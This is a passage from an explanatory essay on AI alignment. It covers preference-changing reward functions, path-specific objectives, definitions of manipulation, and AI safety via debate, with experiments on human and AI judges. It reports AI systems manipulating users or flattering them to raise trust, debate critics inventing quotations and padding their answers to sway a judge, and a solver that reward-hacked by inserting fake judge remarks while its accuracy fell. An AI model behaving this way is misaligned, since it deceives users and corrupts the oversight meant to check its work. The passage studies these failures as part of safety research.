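where γ discounts later rewards and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't cover advice that changes what she wants.

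### Preferences that the answer can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's state of mind θ includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ for judging the AI's actions. Those actions can move the person from one θ to another, so a developer has to decide which reward function to use.

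They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist but would be glad of it afterwards. He rates conspiracy content at −100 now and would rate it at +100 once it had changed him. If the AI shows him such content at each of H steps and Bob rates each step as it happens, the total is

−100 + 100 · (H − 1)

The AI breaks even after two steps and starts to gain at the third. Using Bob's initial judgement instead would protect this Bob, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one and would push him back if he later changed his mind.

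Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making him easier to satisfy |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays |
| The person at the end | Any change pays if he endorses it afterwards |
| The person at the start | The AI can lock in views he would have outgrown |
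| The person he would have become without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that course, and some unwanted influence remains |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change him for the worse |
| Every state of mind he could reach | The AI may act only if none of them would prefer inaction, which often rules out everything |

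Idealized preferences are what a person would want if he were better informed or free of bias. They belong in the row for preferences chosen as correct. Carroll and colleagues illustrate one problem with this approach using Derek, who badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. If an AI helps him become one, he will come to wish it hadn't.

The last standard requires an AI's policy π to satisfy

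EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total as judged by state of mind θ. For an answerer this can forbid plain information. Someone who is sure that his diagnosis is a hoax may rate a true explanation below silence, and under this rule the system would then have to stay silent. Judging only by his final view would allow the explanation, but it would also allow any trick that he later felt grateful for.

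If the system is rewarded for what the asker ends up knowing, somebody still has to choose the test questions, even though the answers are graded against the facts instead of the asker's preferences. If the test covers only what a car owner is interested in now, it will leave out a bearing he has never heard of. If it covers what interests him after he reads the answer, the system can score better by leaving him incurious. If it covers what he would want to know if he understood cars, somebody has to work out what that is. This is easy enough for a car, but people disagree about which facts matter in politics or religion.

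People help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems can make similar compromises.

### Reward that bypasses the changed mind

Judging by the person the asker would have become without the AI is close to an earlier proposal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. They score an action a by

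U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the usual reward and Z_ā is the state that the delicate part would have been in after some default action ā, such as doing nothing. Anything the action achieves by changing Z is left out of the score.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. It responds to where the person is but doesn't move them to raise its score.

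If this objective covered all of an asker's beliefs, it would remove everything that a reward for understanding is meant to measure. When the owner's beliefs are held at what they would have been without an answer, every answer gets the same score, so training can't favor better answers. A developer has to choose which changes in the asker's mind can affect the reward, and might include his belief about the engine but exclude his mood, his trust in the system and his political views.

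Suppose the owner accepts a true answer with a probability equal to his trust in the system, and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right. With a trust of 0.6, he ends up right 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 80% of the time. Compliments that raise his trust to 0.9 raise this to 95%, so a reward for correct belief would encourage them. If trust is treated as delicate, the score is calculated with trust fixed at 0.6, so the answer scores 80% with or without compliments. But the system also gets no credit for trust it earns honestly, for example by showing him a mechanic's report.

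Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. For example, an accurate answer that happens to frighten people would still score well. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation of content recommendation, where users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability and consider hard to prove.

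Experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps, so a developer would need a simulation or further assumptions. The effects of a single answer are easier to identify, but the developer still has to observe beliefs and decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing the delicate parts as a complicated ethical decision.

### Informing and manipulating

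The developer wants to reward answers that inform people and don't manipulate them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. A developer can use a causal diagram to check incentives before training, but incentives belong to the training set-up, so they don't distinguish one answer from another.

Intent is hard to use as a criterion because honest explanation can also satisfy it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reports a definition under which a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits when it does. A system rewarded for the asker's correct beliefs could meet all four conditions when it explains something clearly and honestly, just as a good teacher does. Scoring harm requires a standard for the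 asker's interests, which again means choosing among Carroll and colleagues' eight standards.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by its covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. A reward could roughly account for this. After the reader has stated her belief, the developer could tell her which techniques the answer used and score only the belief she still holds. Flattery might lose some of its effect once she knew about it, while a sound argument should keep most of its force. But somebody has to identify the techniques correctly, and the score still depends on her state of mind.

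*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on how the answerer changes a belief. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in people's judgment, whereas persuasion can offer reasons that they can consciously evaluate. A developer could test for manipulation by using the same technique to support a false answer with other readers, then subtracting the shift toward the false answer from the shift toward the true one. If a frightening story moves readers 30 points toward the truth and 28 points toward a falsehood, it scores 2. A calculation that readers can check might move them 30 points toward the truth and 5 toward a falsehood, and score 25. The test would also penalize a bare appeal to an expert's authority, which may work equally well for true and false claims. But most people have to rely on such appeals for much of what they know, as the owner does to know whether his bearing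 is worn.

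## Two AIs arguing before a judge: debate

The owner of the knocking car has to take somebody's word about the bearing, and a single adviser can choose which evidence he hears. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second adviser who is rewarded for showing that the first is wrong. They accept that an answering AI will aim for a favourable verdict from its judge, so they propose training an equally able opponent with the same aim.

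### The game

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The exchange is needed only in training. Afterwards an asker can simply receive an answer from step 2.

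In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the asker's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind.

Each debater chooses its own position. It may argue that the question has no clear answer, but it has to defend that claim too. An evasive reply about the car would lose to an opponent that could show what the noise indicates.

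Debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If she is lying about the total, at least one of the half counts must be false, and Bob says which. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

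They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing them. The programs could mislead the classifier through their choice of pixels but could not misreport them, so the experiment did not test outright falsehood.

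### What each debater wants from the judge

The causal chain still runs through a mind:

both debaters' arguments → judge's belief → verdict → reward

Both debaters therefore have a control incentive over the judge's belief. Each gains by persuading her, whether or not its claims are true, and the only check on it is its opponent's incentive to do the same.

A simple model shows what has to be true for this to work. Let the log odds that the honest side wins be

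d + h − l

where d is how much easier the truth is to defend, h is how far the honest side's rhetoric moves the judge, and l is how far the liar's does. If the debaters are equally persuasive, h and l cancel and only d remains. With d = 1, the honest side wins 73% of the time, so a debater does better by choosing the true answer. If the liar's rhetoric is worth 1.5 more than the honest side's, that falls to 38%, and training favours the lie. If d is zero, the debaters can be perfectly matched and the verdict is still a coin toss.

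*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) slightly supports a positive d. But its questions were subjective, so it can't show whether the debaters' beliefs were true.

### People as judges

In early experiments with questions about a long story, short debates did not help judges who could read part of the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that longer debates did help judges who saw only what the debaters quoted. In 2024, Khan and colleagues again found gains when the text was hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything. Part of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters giving the judge evidence from the hidden text.

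Later studies recorded what judges believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human and AI judges about little-known scientific and technical developments. They selected the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after either a debate or a consultation with a single adviser. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters or the adviser.

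| Judge | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 84.8% → 90.4% |

The human gain is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates happened to start below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so a debate that only led them to guess could account for about half of the rise. With roughly 90 judges, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the range includes 50%. The most accurate human verdicts came from groups whose members voted separately, with confident votes counting for more, and these groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

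When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate was no better than a single adviser, and its accuracy fell with both. Results for AI judges were more encouraging in the earlier COVID-19 study, where language models imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rhetorical terms in the model above. In the study, 369 judges read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a slanted style, such as needless jargon, padding or fallacies. The slanted style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

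The researchers kept only slanted debates that swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary test, so jargon probably has a weaker effect on average. Training would select for similar arguments, though, since it reinforces whatever sways the judge. The researchers also never had both sides use these styles at once, even though a zero-sum game encourages both to do so, so the study doesn't show whether the effects would cancel out.

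### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers who can't afford human judges for every debate will use models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, another copy read the solution and said whether it agreed.

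On three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in the main comparison, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. On the other two pairs, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference on any pair.

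Those debaters had not trained against their judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic.

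In the debate version, the same network also learned to play a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded by an automatic answer checker. The stability matters more than the slightly higher peak, because on questions without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

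The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only when the judge rejected them, so late in training it rarely conceded and often complained about ambiguities in the wording of a problem. Irving and colleagues had wanted both debaters to be free to agree, but this reward discouraged the critic from agreeing. In trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With a much weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them, though letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

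Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment, also saw the solver's accuracy rise while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. In a further test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. It made slow progress, even though a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately.

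### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could expose Alice's lie about the primes because he could count the primes in any range. Suppose instead that the question is whether one very large number x is prime, and that x is the product of two large primes. Alice says x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that x isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. He has to guess a range, and he will probably guess wrong and lose the debate.

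This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after such arguments arose unplanned in experiments where people debated questions, many of them about physics. Under these rules, refuting a lie can be harder than telling it, even when both debaters know it is a lie.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability p is too low or too high. If she says too low, her reward is

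y − p

where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she says too high, the sign is reversed. They repeat this on the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Suppose there are ten ranges, exactly one contains a factor, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true, while stating that one of the ten must be false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, her average reward is

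0.9 · (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 · (0 − 0.9) = 0

She can gain only by knowing where the flaw is, and then she has to point to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold any dishonest Alice to almost no gain, with computing power not too far above hers. An honest Alice can also win, under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be stable. Stability means that if each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ·ε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof with 20 steps that must all hold has ρ = 20, because any one error ruins it. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem that came from the definition of stability.)

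The protocol rejects a true answer if every available argument for it is unstable. This errs on the side of caution, but it excludes a lot of careful reasoning. Even with a stable argument, an honest Alice may get little reward, since the theorem guarantees her only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 this is 1/256, and for ρ = 20 it is 1/160,000, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. Bob's computation also grows eightfold with each claim added to a step, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time.

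The theorem assumes that the person judges the final small claim correctly. Whether people can do so depends partly on how well they resist a persuasive AI.

### How persuasive the machines are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

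Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap to 4.1 points in the follow-up study. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Before the restriction, its messages averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

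The persuaders in these experiments had no opponent, so the results describe a single adviser more closely than a debate. They also concern opinions about policy, where most disputes have no known correct answer. But they suggest that a human judge can't be relied on to filter out false claims without help, so the other debater has to point them out. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this doesn't help much in training, where the judge gives her verdict while the arguments are fresh.

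An equally fast opponent cancels the advantage of speed only if refuting a claim takes no longer than making one. Suppose a liar fits eight claims into 100 words, four of them false, and each refutation takes 50 words. With the same allowance, the honest side can refute only two. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against a debater for a single exposed falsehood, which would settle this debate correctly, but they feared that people would still believe a convincing claim after a different one was refuted. The 2023 story experiments dropped the rule that a judge must vote against a debater caught lying. Without that rule, the liar in this example still has six unrefuted claims, and people seem to be persuaded by the number of claims.

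Shorter turns would restrict the liar, but they would also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their own word limits.
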